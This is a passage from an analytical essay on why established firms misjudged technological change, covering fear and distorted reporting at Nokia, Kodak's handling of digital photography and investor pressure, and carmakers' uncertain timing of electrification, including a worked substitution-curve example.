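Top managers also made the problem worse through the people they chose to trust. A software executive said that whenever he explained what could not be done in time, somebody else promised to do it, and he lost some of his responsibilities. Top managers told the researchers that they wanted new people and that they listened more to those with a clear plan, especially in a crisis. Managers with long service and secure reputations were the least afraid and the most candid, but they sounded negative and had less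 influence. Choosing people this way can make reports too optimistic even if everyone believes what they say.

A top manager with a software background might have recognized that the reports were misleading. One engineer-turned-manager said that a competent person could pick up a prototype and tell how much work remained. Nokia's top managers said they had no real software expertise. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs at Apple, who also frightened his staff but spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display, so engineers could not easily mislead him. The comparison is a thought experiment based on published accounts of Jobs, and Vuori and Huy did not study Apple the way they studied Nokia. But it suggests that fear distorts reporting most when the boss cannot check the work.

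They add that the effect should be weaker where mistakes show up immediately, as on a flight deck. In software, and perhaps inside an AI lab, a false progress report can go undetected for months.

### The next phone before the operating system

According to a top manager, Nokia's products came out one or two years late, but in every conversation they were reported to be only a month or two away. A six-month improvement therefore never seemed worth starting, because it would have delayed a phone that was supposedly almost finished.

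Symbian badly needed such improvements. Programmers could not easily divide the old system into separate parts, so a change for one phone could cause trouble elsewhere. Nokia ran 40 to 50 product programmes a year, and each product unit persuaded top management that it needed its own changes. The software teams patched the system to get the next phone out and never had time to modernize it. Vuori and Huy call this "temporal myopia", a focus on short-term products at the expense of long-term development. They think the top managers decided fairly sensibly given the information they had, which indicated that the company could do both.

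When a phone was late or disappointing, top managers demanded more speed, which led to more shortcuts in the software and gave middle managers more bad news to hide.

The effect on the products was slow to appear. The N95 of 2007 had no touch screen, but it became Nokia's most profitable phone ever. Nokia's first touch-screen phone of this period, the 5800, sold well in 2008 but arrived about a year and a half late. In 2009 Nokia launched the N97 to beat the iPhone. One top manager called it a "total fiasco", and another admitted that its problems had come as a surprise. The N8 followed in 2010, a year behind schedule.

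Nokia's share of smartphone sales fell from 49 per cent in 2007 to 41 in 2008, 39 in 2009 and 34 in 2010. Apple's rose from 3 to 16 per cent over the same years. In 2011 Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, replaced the company's own smartphone software with Microsoft's. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell Microsoft its phone business. According to INSEAD's *The Nokia Story* (2025), Nokia's market value dropped from $156 billion in October 2007 to $7.5 billion in June 2012.

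### Bad choices and too many reorganizations

*The curse of agility* (Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues, 2021) rejects fear as the explanation. The researchers interviewed 28 former Nokia executives and industry experts, mostly with technical backgrounds, and looked for decisions that could explain the failure. They object that finding frightened managers in a failing company does not show that fear caused the failure. They also note that Huy had studied emotions and fear in organizations long before he studied Nokia, so "the hammer existed before the nail". This is a fair warning that researchers' earlier work can shape what they look for, but it doesn't show that the fear at Nokia was imaginary.

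In Lamberg and colleagues' account, Nokia was too slow to give up Symbian, in which it kept investing for years after the iPhone appeared, and too quick to start and stop alternatives. Maemo, a newer system based on Linux, was already running on phones that customers could buy. In 2010 Nokia stopped it and moved the resources to MeeGo, a joint project with Intel that progressed slowly when delays were especially damaging. Nokia had also chosen a cheaper type of processor around 2007, so its expensive phones had to offer the same features as their rivals with less computing power. By the time Symbian was plainly outdated, none of Nokia's own replacements was ready.

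Lamberg and colleagues trace these decisions to a management philosophy called strategic agility. Nokia's leaders believed that a company stays quick by moving people around, changing its structure and letting internal projects compete. They made three large changes to the structure between 2000 and 2013, and other important changes nearly every year, but decisions became slower. Engineers had several bosses, product projects depended on platforms they did not control, and the teams behind competing systems tried to undermine one another. Nokia was not short of money for software, since it spent almost €19 billion on buying back its own shares.

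Yves Doz, a professor at the business school INSEAD, wrote a book about Nokia with Keeley Wilson. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Strategic Decisions That Caused Nokia's Failure*, he argues that the company had begun to collapse from within well before Apple and Google entered the market. He particularly emphasizes a 2004 reorganization into a matrix, a structure in which product managers and managers of shared resources have to negotiate with each other. Nokia's middle managers had neither the experience nor the training for this, and several important executives left. By 2009 the company was using 57 incompatible versions of Symbian.

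Doz had once been more impressed by Nokia's way of working. Lamberg and colleagues point out that he and Mikko Kosonen developed the idea of strategic agility largely from their experience at Nokia, and they quote the two praising how the company had outmanoeuvred Ericsson.

His explanation also allows for fear as a partial cause. He mentions an abrasive chief executive, and the summary of *Lessons to be learned from Nokia's experience in the mobile communications sector* (Doz, 2019) blames decisions based on "organisational, relational and emotional factors".

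### What the top managers knew

The accounts all describe an overburdened Symbian, product units that took resources from software, and top managers who lacked technical knowledge. Constant reorganization appears even in Vuori and Huy's study, as a source of fear. The accounts disagree most sharply about what the top managers knew. Lamberg and colleagues think the managers saw Symbian's problems clearly and realistically, whereas Vuori and Huy think they were much too optimistic.

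Both could be right, because knowing that a system is poor is different from knowing how long it will take to fix or replace. An executive may have accepted every criticism of Symbian and still believed that the next version would be ready in two months.

Some bad news did reach the top. Lee Williams, who worked on Symbian, later said that he and his colleagues got no support after telling the responsible leaders directly that the system's network of manufacturers and suppliers would falter without better tools for developers, a workable app store and a secure budget. Vuori and Huy's evidence includes a MeeGo leader who warned of a delay of six months or more and was told that his team would have to run faster. In these cases leaders received the warnings but either did not believe them or did not commit resources. One top manager admitted that they had believed in the software partly because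 the alternative, becoming a mere hardware maker, was "horrible".

*Nokia ran out of time and patience* (Lamberg et al., University of Jyväskylä, 2019) argues that nobody in top management would have stopped a great phone if the company had developed one. That is probably true, but it doesn't contradict Vuori and Huy, who say that the top managers wanted a great phone and wrongly believed they were about to get one.

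A better objection is that fear alone cannot explain why Nokia started to fail when it did. Ollila ran Nokia from 1992 to 2006, and interviewees described him as frightening during those years, yet the company became the world's largest maker of mobile phones in that time. Vuori and Huy can answer that fear became more harmful once Nokia had to compete in software, where its leaders could not judge progress for themselves. The radio specialist's account that he had not seen the problem before 2007 fits this answer, though he is only one person.

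### Evidence that could decide between them

Dated internal records would best show whether bad news stopped moving upward. For one delayed phone, a researcher could compare the engineers' own estimates and fault lists with the progress reports that executives received and the minutes of the meetings where they allocated money. If the estimates became more optimistic at each level, people really did filter out bad news as they reported upward. If executives received accurate dates and still favoured the next phone, the problem was what they were willing to commit to, and fear among middle managers would matter much less.

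It would also help to compare Nokia with Motorola, Ericsson and Sony, which dropped out of the competition in phones too. Lamberg and colleagues suggest studying why they did. If their engineers reported problems candidly and the companies still failed in much the same way, fear would seem to be a minor cause of Nokia's failure. Samsung was apparently the only traditional phone maker to prosper after the change, and it did so by adopting Google's Android system. This hints that Nokia might have lost even with fully honest reports if its leaders had still insisted on their own software.

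Lamberg and colleagues concede that all research on Nokia, including their own, remains tentative without access to the company's archives. They also cannot show exactly how the reorganizations led to the poor technical decisions. Doz and Wilson's book also relies on interviews with senior managers, according to INSEAD's *The inside story behind the rapid decline of Nokia*. The design archive shows that people at Nokia noticed the iPhone at once, but the main dispute was never about whether they noticed it.

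Interviews held afterwards can establish that people remember being afraid, and specific episodes make those memories more believable, but interviews cannot show how much of a delay came from fear and how much from a difficult operating system. People also mix later knowledge into their memories. One top manager recalled his shock in 2005 on hearing that the iPhone would run "iOS", a name Apple was not yet using even when it unveiled the phone in 2007. He may well have been shocked, but he described it using a name he learned later.

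The fear explanation also gives both groups an excuse, since middle managers can say they were too scared to speak and top managers can say nobody told them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although a manager who admits to doctoring charts also makes himself look bad.

In their paper, Vuori and Huy write that they "do not claim that fear was the only factor". In INSEAD Knowledge's *What Could Have Saved Nokia, and What Can Other Companies Learn?*, they call collective emotions "a big part of the story". In INSEAD Alumni Magazine, they go further, dismissing technical inferiority as an explanation and saying that Nokia lost because of its managers' fears. Their interviews support the paper's more cautious claim much better. Fear probably kept bad news about the software from Nokia's leaders, but nobody has shown that the leaders would have saved the phone business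 if they had heard it.

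## Why a correct forecast did not save Kodak

Kodak's leaders had decades of warning about digital photography, whereas Nokia's may have learned too late how badly their software was doing. Kodak dominated film for most of the twentieth century and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with This Picture* tells the familiar story that Kodak engineer Steven Sasson invented the digital camera in 1975 and the company failed to commercialize it.

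Lucas and Goh (2009) develop this story in *Disruptive technology*, starting from Clayton Christensen's theory that well-run companies reject disruptive technologies for sensible reasons. At first only the least profitable customers want the new product, and a good company has procedures for weeding out ideas that its customers haven't asked for. By the time its best customers do ask, it is too late. Lucas and Goh add a struggle inside the firm between employees who try to change it and those whose old skills have become "core rigidities". They argue that Kodak's culture, its bureaucracy and above all its middle managers slowed the response. Film is a physical, chemical product, and these managers could not learn "to think digitally" even under a succession of new chief executives.

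Tellier (2024), in *Is Kodak's collapse a closed case?*, complains that much of the research on Kodak starts from Christensen's theory and uses the company to illustrate it rather than test it. A better approach is to check the theory against Kodak's records, which should show late investment and few digital products if the company missed the change.

### The camera Kodak shelved

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, went through those records and found something different. Sasson did build the first portable digital camera in 1975, using a light-sensitive chip developed by Bell Labs. The camera weighed 3.5 kilos and needed 23 seconds between shots. He and his manager presented it to senior management several times, and Kodak patented it but did not develop it for sale. Managers doubted customers wanted to look at photographs on a television,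 and thought the resolution was too low and the cost too high.

Sony soon put those objections to the test. In August 1981 it demonstrated an electronic camera called the Mavica, which it expected to sell for about $660. The camera did not reach the market until 1987, when it cost $4,000 in the United States and recorded 380,000 pixels, the dots that make up a digital image. Four-fifths of the film cameras in use at the time cost less than $50, and their pictures were as good as those of a digital camera with more than two million pixels. By then Sony and its rivals were aiming at newspapers, which would accept poor pictures if they arrived quickly. Kodak's managers were right about the consumer market for well over a decade.

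They also seem to have been right about the longer run. In 1978 Kodak forecast a switch to digital in the 2000s, and digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. Some caution is warranted, because Vinokurova and Kapoor's 2022 draft mentions the forecast only briefly and their published article omits it. But the case for Kodak's foresight does not depend on that forecast. *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, an insider's account by Willy Shih in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when he joined in 1997, management was constantly tracking how fast digital was replacing film.

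### What Kodak built

Between 1966 and 2006 Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development, more than 5 per cent of its revenue. That figure covers everything from film chemistry to drugs. The draft puts the digital share at a third of the research budget from the early 1980s, and Tellier puts it at two-thirds by about 2000.

With that money, Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986. In 1989 CBS News used a Kodak device to send pictures from Tiananmen Square over telephone lines after the Chinese government had blocked satellite video. Kodak began selling digital cameras to professional photographers in 1991, designed one of the first consumer models for Apple in 1994, and led the American market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005. In the mid-1990s its chief executive and chief financial officer tried to sell the whole company and held merger talks with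 firms including Xerox, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, which suggests they did not think the business was safe.

Many of the people Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed, including Sasson, Shih and former chief executive George Fisher, had built these products or run the company while it sold them, so they had good reason to remember it favorably. But patents, launch dates and market shares don't depend on anyone's memory, and they are enough to rule out the simple story that Kodak invented the digital camera and then neglected it.

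Kodak's heavy investment in digital photography is less damaging to Lucas and Goh's account, because middle managers can obstruct work that is well funded. Shih, who ran Kodak's digital camera division from 1997 to 2003, thinks people exaggerate the internal resistance. The division was separate from film and had no old factories to protect. Even so, he recalls that some managers from the film business felt entitled to jobs in the new one or wanted control over how it sold its products, which he says caused "internal strife". His admission is more believable because he had a stake in defending his division. The strife was a real problem, but it could hardly have bankrupted a company that was selling more digital cameras in America than anyone else.

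### Measured against film

Vinokurova and Kapoor begin their own explanation with how profitable film was. Making colour film required laying up to 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, on a plastic sheet moving at 300 feet per minute, so only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. Kodak's managers compared every new business with film, and none they tried was nearly as profitable.

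Comparing digital's profits with film's was misleading. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that film earns $1 billion a year but will disappear within ten years whatever the company does, and that a digital business would earn $100 million a year indefinitely. The digital business looks like a waste of effort next to film, but the company can't keep film's profits by rejecting digital. The sensible comparison is between the digital business and whatever else the company could do with the money.

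Kodak's digital business did not break even until 2003. In 1992 a securities analyst put the operating losses from what he called Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" at $200 million to $400 million a year. George Fisher, Kodak's chief executive, expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year.

Nobody at Kodak knew which product would make money or when. A digital camera was of little use to a family until they also had a powerful enough computer, a decent printer and batteries that lasted. As late as 1996, printing one large colour photograph at home could take ten minutes. These improvements came from different industries on different schedules, so Kodak could not speed them up by spending more on cameras. "We thought that digital would come fast," Fisher said, "and when it did not, we had to come up with an interim strategy."

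Film, meanwhile, continued to make money. Its growth had slowed to about 4 per cent a year by the early 1980s, but sales did not start to fall until 2001. This could be described as an "illusion of resilience", Adner and Kapoor's term, from their work on the pace of substitution, for a period when the old technology seems to thrive only because the new one is late. Every year in the 1990s, Kodak's managers saw new evidence that film was a sound business and that digital was draining the company's resources.

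Film profits also had to fund Kodak's attempts to expand beyond photography. In 1975 the company entered the copier market with a machine so good that Xerox's future chief executive compared its effect on his colleagues to an atomic bomb. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the high-volume segment. Xerox then overhauled itself, and by 1984 Kodak's share was below 20 per cent. The 2022 draft treats copiers as the closest Kodak came to inertia, because managers used to selling cheap cameras through dealers were reluctant to build a national sales force and rent out expensive machines. The published article puts much more weight on Xerox's size. Both explanations are plausible, and neither has much to do with poor forecasting.

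In 1988 Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, mostly with borrowed money. The health division soon provided a quarter of Kodak's earnings, but interest payments left too little for developing new drugs. When Fisher arrived in 1993, he found that the chemical, photography and drug businesses all needed capital, but only film produced it. By the end of 1994 he had disposed of the chemical and drug businesses to concentrate on photography.

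Kodak was therefore relying on digital imaging when the consumer market arrived, and so were many other companies. Shih attributes this competition to the digital camera's modular design. Its parts fit together in standard ways, so a good engineer could buy them all and assemble a camera without a century of experience. Prices fell quickly. In Lehigh Business' *Natalya Vinokurova on What Happened to Kodak?* (2025), Vinokurova says that even the top market share was not enough to make money, because there were dozens of competitors. Smartphones then took most of the market from all of these companies.

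Kodak also found it expensive to shrink. Its film factories were efficient because they were enormous, and film has a limited shelf life. Shih remembers a year's sales of one type of film falling below the size of a single production batch. Smaller batches raised the cost of each roll, while dropping a product pushed its remaining users towards digital. Even with a perfect forecast of film's decline, Kodak would have had to work out how to run a huge factory at a fraction of its capacity.

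### Film quality as the yardstick

Kodak's frames affected what it built more than whether it invested. Sony had come to digital photography from video cameras and accepted pictures that looked good enough on a television. Kodak judged digital images by how close they came to its own 35-millimetre film. In 1982 its chief executive, Walter Fallon, told a trade convention that one frame of Kodak's film held as much information as an image from a camera with about 18.5 million sensor elements. When Kodak unveiled its prize-winning 1.4-million-pixel sensor four years later, a senior executive noted that it still fell short of film by a factor of 15.

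That was the right standard for a professional photographer. Most amateurs, however, owned cheap cameras whose pictures were equivalent to a little over two million pixels. The 1986 sensor had less than a tenth of the pixels it needed by Fallon's standard, but more than half by the amateurs' standard. A forecaster could therefore get very different dates for "good enough" from the same sensor. The high standard probably did not delay Kodak much by itself, because the sensor's price was a bigger obstacle than its resolution, but it did steer the company towards products that few consumers wanted.

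From 1992, Kodak's Photo CD let customers shoot on ordinary film and get back a disc of digital images along with their prints. Kodak thought that hybrids of film and digital technology would suit consumers better than a purely electronic camera. It meant people to view the images on televisions, but each image had about 18 million pixels, roughly 16 times as many as the televisions of the time could display, so much of the quality Kodak was selling was invisible. The disc was more useful to estate agents and professional photographers, but according to the draft, Kodak aimed it at consumers because its consumer division was the largest and had the most to spend on marketing.

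Kodak's next hybrid for amateurs, the Advanced Photo System, recorded digital information on a new kind of film. Kodak and four Japanese companies expected to sell eight million of the cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that many. Some hybrids did better. Kodak's photo kiosks made a profit, and its Cineon system, which let film-makers edit digitally while still shooting on film, prolonged the life of a valuable business. Hybrids worked where customers already had a reason to keep using film, so Kodak's preference for them wasn't simply a mistake.

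A more damaging assumption was that people would keep printing their photographs. Shih says that management did not fully recognize what digital imaging would do to printing, and the error outlasted the film business. In 2005 Kodak made Antonio Perez, formerly of Hewlett-Packard, its chief executive, and in 2007 it launched a line of home inkjet printers. It expected people who took more pictures to print more of them and buy more ink. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year, and people began to view and share pictures on their phones without printing them.

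As at Polaroid, managers were looking for a consumable to sell, but at Kodak outsiders encouraged them. In 2000, analysts at Lehman Brothers wrote that Kodak needed its own inkjet technology because ink was one of the few products with margins like film's. Kodak may also have seen the alternative. Vinokurova says the company anticipated something like Facebook and Instagram in 1996 but had no way to move into that business from its position at the time.

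Kodak's view of its customers may also have held it back. According to research described by Cambridge Judge Business School, Kodak had defined popular photography as a way of recording family life and saw women as its main customers because they kept the record. Vinokurova and Kapoor argue that Kodak's identity was not fixed, citing the changing descriptions of its business in its filings to the American securities regulator. But those descriptions hardly changed between 1971 and 1993. The many revisions came later, mostly under chief executives hired from outside. If the filings are a fair measure of identity, Kodak's was stable for a long time and became unsettled just when the company needed a clear direction.

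### Analysts who preferred film

Kodak's managers also had to answer to investors. Mary Benner's *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010) codes 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid that securities analysts at five financial firms wrote from 1990 to 2001. According to the publisher's summary, *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (INFORMS, 2010), the analysts mentioned the Advanced Photo System 144 times and the Photo CD 38 times between 1990 and 1996. They never mentioned the DCS 100, Kodak's first digital camera for professionals, although the press ran 493 stories about Kodak's digital products in those years. When analysts upgraded Kodak's shares, they consistently cited film.

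Some of this neglect was reasonable. Between 1991 and 1994, Kodak sold 974 cameras in the first DCS series for at most $25,000 each, or at most about $24 million in total. Kodak's copier business took in $4.1 billion in 1990 alone, so an analyst estimating next year's profit could safely leave the DCS out. The analysts' enthusiasm for hybrids is harder to defend, since their favourite was a commercial disappointment.

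In an earlier theoretical paper, *The incumbent discount*, Benner (2007) argued that an incumbent's share price will fall if a new technology forces it to depart from its stock market identity, the category in which investors have placed it. Tripsas similarly argued that outsiders' beliefs hold an organization to its old identity. A company can limit the fall by offering investors something in return. In *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, Benner and Ranganathan (2011) found that firms that kept investing in a new technology despite pressure from analysts were more likely to announce share buybacks. Kodak did roughly the opposite in 2003.

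### The revolt of 2003

That September the chief executive, Daniel Carp, announced that Kodak would spend $3 billion on digital investments and acquisitions. It planned to expand in printers, photo-processing equipment and medical imaging as well as cameras, and to raise sales from $12.8 billion in 2002 to $20 billion in 2010. Kodak already owed about $3 billion, so Carp proposed to pay for part of this by cutting the yearly dividend from $1.80 to $0.50 a share.

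The shares fell 18 per cent that day, to their lowest price in twenty years. Tellier recounts that Kodak had long attracted investors with generous dividends, so many of its owners had bought the shares for the dividend Carp was cutting. About a hundred shareholders, together holding a quarter of the company, organized against the plan. They wanted Kodak to cut costs, earn more from its patents, keep using film's potential and pay a dividend at least as large as before. In November the corporate raider Carl Icahn got permission to buy $500 million of its shares.

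In December Kodak's managers changed course, replacing talk of a "shift" to digital with talk of a "transition" in which film would pay for digital growth. They expected film sales to fall by 10 per cent a year in the United States and 5 per cent elsewhere, and hoped to sell more film in China. The shares recovered, but film sales fell by about 30 per cent a year in 2005 and 2006. At the expected rates, Kodak would have kept between 81 and 90 per cent of its film sales after two years, but it kept only about 49 per cent.

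Tellier goes too far when he concludes that Carp's strategy was "never actually implemented" because the shareholders rejected it. Kodak still spent $750 million on a dental imaging company and a digital printing business, and Tellier reports that it did not scrap the plan entirely. He is more convincing when he says that the need to satisfy investors made managers optimistic about film. Kodak had just promised to rely on film for several years, which gave managers a strong incentive to believe that film would last.

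The dissidents were not obviously wrong. Digital cameras turned out to be a poor business, and standalone ones had only a few good years left, so Carp's plan might have lost $3 billion faster. If nobody at Kodak could find a profitable use for film's earnings, paying them out to shareholders was reasonable, even though it would have meant a smaller company or none. Kodak followed neither course consistently. By 2003 digital cameras were already outselling film cameras, so the revolt cannot explain what Kodak did in the 25 years before it.

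### Fujifilm had the same forecast

Fujifilm is a useful comparison because it knew much the same things as Kodak. According to an Economist article quoted in Kastelle's *Lessons From Kodak's S-Curve Problems* (2012), both companies realized in the 1980s that photography would go digital, and both kept taking what profit they could from film while investing in digital technology. Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft shows that the two companies spent similar shares of their sales on research. Like Kodak, Fujifilm sold hybrids and was a partner in the Advanced Photo System. It also moved into drugs and cosmetics.

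Shih attributes Fujifilm's survival to its decision to build on its capabilities rather than its existing market. It applied its skills in organic chemistry and high-speed coating to other complex materials. Kodak had the same skills and had owned a large chemical company, Eastman Chemical, but spun it off under Fisher, partly to reduce Kodak's debt. Eastman Chemical later became a major producer of chemicals, fibres and plastics.

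Two companies can't settle the matter, and Fujifilm had the advantage of being smaller, with less of a consumer film business to replace. But the comparison shows that whether digital photography would replace film is a separate question from whether a film company could make a living from digital photography. Kodak's managers answered the first question correctly but tended to treat the two as one. Shih admits that walking away from such a successful consumer business would have been hard for Kodak's leaders to accept, and that business schools don't teach managers to do it.

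### Where Kodak's judgement failed

Of the five steps, noticing is the easiest to rule out as the point of failure. Kodak had assigned 22 researchers to electronic sensors by 1972 and was competing with Sony and Canon by 1987. Reporting upward does not seem to have been the main problem either. Managers heard Sasson out, and senior managers followed the decline of film closely. They avoided discussing it in public, Shih says, because they feared that retailers would give film less shelf space and so bring the decline on, and critics took their silence for ignorance.

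Kodak's managers understood early that sensors would replace film, but they overestimated how much resolution would matter and wrongly assumed that people would keep printing their photos. The assumption about printing shaped the company's last big investment.

Kodak's most serious failures were in commitment and timing, which are hard to separate. It committed plenty of money but divided it among copiers, drugs and several kinds of digital product. It sold two of those businesses after years of losses or debt, and had four chief executives between 1990 and 2012. According to the draft, Kodak narrowed its search before anyone could know which route would work. It might have held on longer if it had known when consumers would switch to digital, but "in the 2000s" was far too vague for a company losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. When managers did work with exact dates, they got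 them wrong. In the 1990s they expected consumers to take up digital cameras sooner than they did, and after 2003 they expected film to last longer than it did.

Better judgement might not have saved Kodak in anything like its old form. Vinokurova describes the difficulty as "seeing things coming but not knowing when they will come", and says she can recommend only experimenting widely and being patient with the results. Even if Kodak had known exactly when film would end, it would still have had to discover that digital cameras would earn very little and that most people would soon carry one in their phone.

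## How carmakers misjudged the pace of electrification in both directions

Like Kodak's managers, the heads of established car companies knew for years that a new technology was coming but struggled to say when. In 2016 Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of Daimler, compared electric cars to ketchup in a bottle: "You know that something is coming, but not when or how much." The quote appears in *When Incumbents Change Their Mind* (Bidmon and Bohnsack, 2019), a study of what German car bosses said about electric cars over 25 years.

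Most established carmakers were slow to switch to electric cars, and Chinese companies got ahead of them. Several then spent heavily on electric models and factories that they later cancelled or cut back. By March 2026, carmakers including Stellantis, Ford, Honda and General Motors had announced write-downs of more than $70 billion on their electric plans. A company takes a write-down when a factory or project is worth less than its accounts show.

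### Why small errors about pace grow large

Forecasters often describe the replacement of one technology by another with a substitution curve, which gives the new technology's market share over time. A common version is:

f / (1 − f) = exp(k(t − t0))

Here f is the new technology's share of sales, t is the time in years and t0 is when that share reaches half. The left-hand side is the new technology's odds, meaning its sales divided by the old one's. The odds grow by the same factor every year, set by k. If k is about 0.69, they double yearly.

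The table starts with a new technology that has 1 per cent of the market. The last column shows what someone would predict by drawing a straight line through the first three years of the faster curve.

| Year | Odds double every year | Odds double every 18 months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 4% | 7.5% |
| 7 | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | 91% | 51% | 23% |

After three years the two curves are less than four percentage points apart, a gap that one popular model or a generous subsidy could explain. By year seven they are 36 points apart. The new technology reaches half the market in year seven on the faster curve and in year ten on the slower one. If a carmaker built enough capacity for the faster curve and sales followed the slower one, it would be using little more than a third of that capacity in year seven.

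People who extrapolate exponential growth by intuition usually guess too low. In experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to extend it. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. A carmaker's planners can avoid this mistake by using spreadsheets, but the board still has to decide whether to believe their forecast, and a correct forecast of exponential growth tends to look absurd.

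Electric car sales grew in roughly this way. Worldwide sales of electrified vehicles rose from a few thousand in 2010 to more than 10 million in 2022, according to figures that Lütkehaus and Hoppmann cite. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, sales doubled about eleven times in twelve years.

Extrapolating from past growth is risky too. Geels, Smith Stegen and colleagues report in *The temporal evolution of resistance strategies during low-carbon transitions* (2025) that the electric share of German car sales, apparently including plug-in hybrids, rose from 3 per cent in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2022. The ratio of electric to other car sales grew about 2.4-fold a year over that period. An analyst who assumed the same growth would continue would have predicted an electric share of about 73 per cent for 2024. The actual share was 19 per cent, after a court decision had halted subsidies.

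The formula assumes that once a new technology has some market share, it will keep gaining on the old one at the same rate. In Germany, government subsidies had produced part of that gain, and the sales figures didn't show how much. Forecasts that extrapolate from a few years of AI progress run a similar risk.

### Missing chargers and better petrol cars

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) offer an explanation of why some technologies take over within months and others need decades. They distinguish a product's performance in development from its performance in use. An electric car's range depends on its battery and design, but its usefulness on a long journey also depends on where the driver can charge it. Chargers are a complement, something the user needs alongside the product to benefit from it. An excellent product can sell badly if its complements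 lag behind.

The old technology may also keep improving. Petrol cars have gained from better engines and fuel pumps and from cleaner-burning fuel. Adner and Kapoor therefore expect the pace of change to depend on both sides of the race:

| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology has much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements are ready** | Fast replacement | Long coexistence, with the new technology gaining |
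| **Complements are missing** | Almost no change, then very fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

Forecasters are most likely to be surprised when the new technology lacks the complements it needs and the old technology has nearly reached its limits. Sales of the old technology then make it look more resilient than it is, as film sales did at Kodak, until somebody supplies the missing complements.

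Adner and Kapoor tested these ideas on ten generations of the machines that print circuits on silicon, the industry in which Kasper lost to Canon. They interviewed 32 industry experts and measured the time from each generation's first sale until it outsold the one before. Every new generation could print finer detail than the last when it went on sale, and customers knew about it and wanted finer detail. Yet some generations took over almost at once, others did so much later, and three, including x-ray and electron-beam machines, never did.

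The physics helps explain how an old machine could hold out. The smallest detail that a machine can print is roughly:

c × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens

The machine's maker controls the wavelength and the lens, but c depends on the mask that carries the pattern and the light-sensitive coating on the silicon, both of which are complements to the machine. When suppliers improve the coating, c falls, and a customer's existing machine can print finer circuits.

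Adner and Kapoor report strong support for their framework. However, they rated the obstacles only as high or low, and did so for technologies whose outcomes the industry already knew. A forecaster has to rate the obstacles in advance. Even with a correct rating, a carmaker would know only whether to expect a fast or slow change, and would still have to guess what year to open a factory.

Both kinds of delay have mattered in cars. California's 1990 rules required carmakers to make 2 per cent of their sales there zero-emission vehicles by 1998 and 10 per cent by 2003. GM launched an electric car, the EV1, but chargers were scarce and its range was short. California repeatedly weakened its rules, and in 2003 GM recalled and destroyed almost all the EV1s still in use. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann note that every established carmaker temporarily gave up on battery cars in the 2000s. The decision was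 defensible at the time, and Toyota had found that hybrids sold better.

Toyota's managers had given the Prius, a petrol-electric hybrid, a 5 per cent chance of success when they launched it in 1997. Hybrids made up 10 per cent of new-car sales in Japan by 2010, and now make up more than half. American carmakers extended the life of the petrol engine with flex-fuel vehicles, which could also burn ethanol and grew from about 5 per cent of sales in 2003 to nearly 15 per cent in 2011. Geels and colleagues think these vehicles delayed the move to electric cars. Hybrids may have done the same in Japan, where plug-in cars had only 3 per cent of the market in 2024.

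### Where companies look for the bottleneck

To use Adner and Kapoor's framework, a company has to decide what is holding the new technology back, and its frame can influence the answer. The most detailed study of how this happens inside a car company is about self-driving rather than electric cars. For *Autonomous driving and the emergence of new ecosystems*, Le (2023) joined the in-house consultancy of a large car supplier she calls AutoCo and interviewed 30 of its people.

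AutoCo had built its reputation over more than a century on safe and reliable parts. Its engineers decided that the main obstacle to self-driving cars was developing a safety concept that regulators would approve and that would work in mass production. The start-ups they hoped to work with cared more about making cars drive impressively, because that attracted investors. Consultants emphasized sensors and vehicle design in 2016 but data and funding by 2023. Le concludes that companies tend to see the bottleneck where their own strengths lie, and may then invest in the wrong things.

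"The Bottleneck That Wasn't" seems a slightly harsh title for this part of her work, since her own chronology records that proving a self-driving car safe turned out to be an open-ended problem and that Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving businesses. AutoCo's belief was convenient and partly true. It hurt AutoCo mainly because the company was preparing for mass production while potential partners were still judging each other by test drives.

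German carmakers had a similar reason to judge electric cars by what the companies already did well. They were exceptionally good at making powerful engines, and in the early 2000s they thought every alternative less attractive because it cost more, had a shorter range and lacked places to refuel. These drawbacks were real, but a company that waits for an electric car to match its best petrol car on every point will expect the change later than one that asks what an ordinary commuter needs. Kodak made a similar comparison when it measured digital pictures against its own film.

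Executives at different German carmakers shared a background but had very different ideas of what customers wanted and whether electric cars could make money. Their companies also differed in their earlier experience with new technology and in their determination to electrify. A frame common to the whole industry can't explain those differences.

### What car bosses said in public

Bidmon and Bohnsack collected 328 press interviews with the chief executives of Volkswagen, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Audi, and 125 of their letters to shareholders, from 1993 to 2017. Until 2007, the executives mostly described the electric car as immature and said they were experimenting. From 2007 to 2014, they called it inferior but said they were investing in improvements. After 2014, they said it was ready and that they were going "all-in".

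Bidmon and Bohnsack found that the same managers raised and lowered expectations throughout the period as the occasion required, even though they appear to have gradually changed their minds. A boss might call a first electric model "the beginning of a new era" when defending an investment and "not the solution to everything" when defending petrol engines. Managers compared the change to the arrival of smartphones to suggest that it could come quickly, and cited their own unsuccessful eco-cars of the 1990s to suggest that it would not. Some flatly denied that electric motors had a future, but only in the earliest years.

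Bidmon and Bohnsack think the executives kept the timing vague on purpose, so that investors, journalists and others could each hear something acceptable. If so, researchers who use shareholder letters to measure beliefs, as the fibre optics studies did, have another reason for caution. The letters may show that a chief executive was paying attention to electric cars, but not when he thought people would buy them. But an executive who had no idea of the date would sound much the same, and Zetsche's remark about ketchup may have been sincere.

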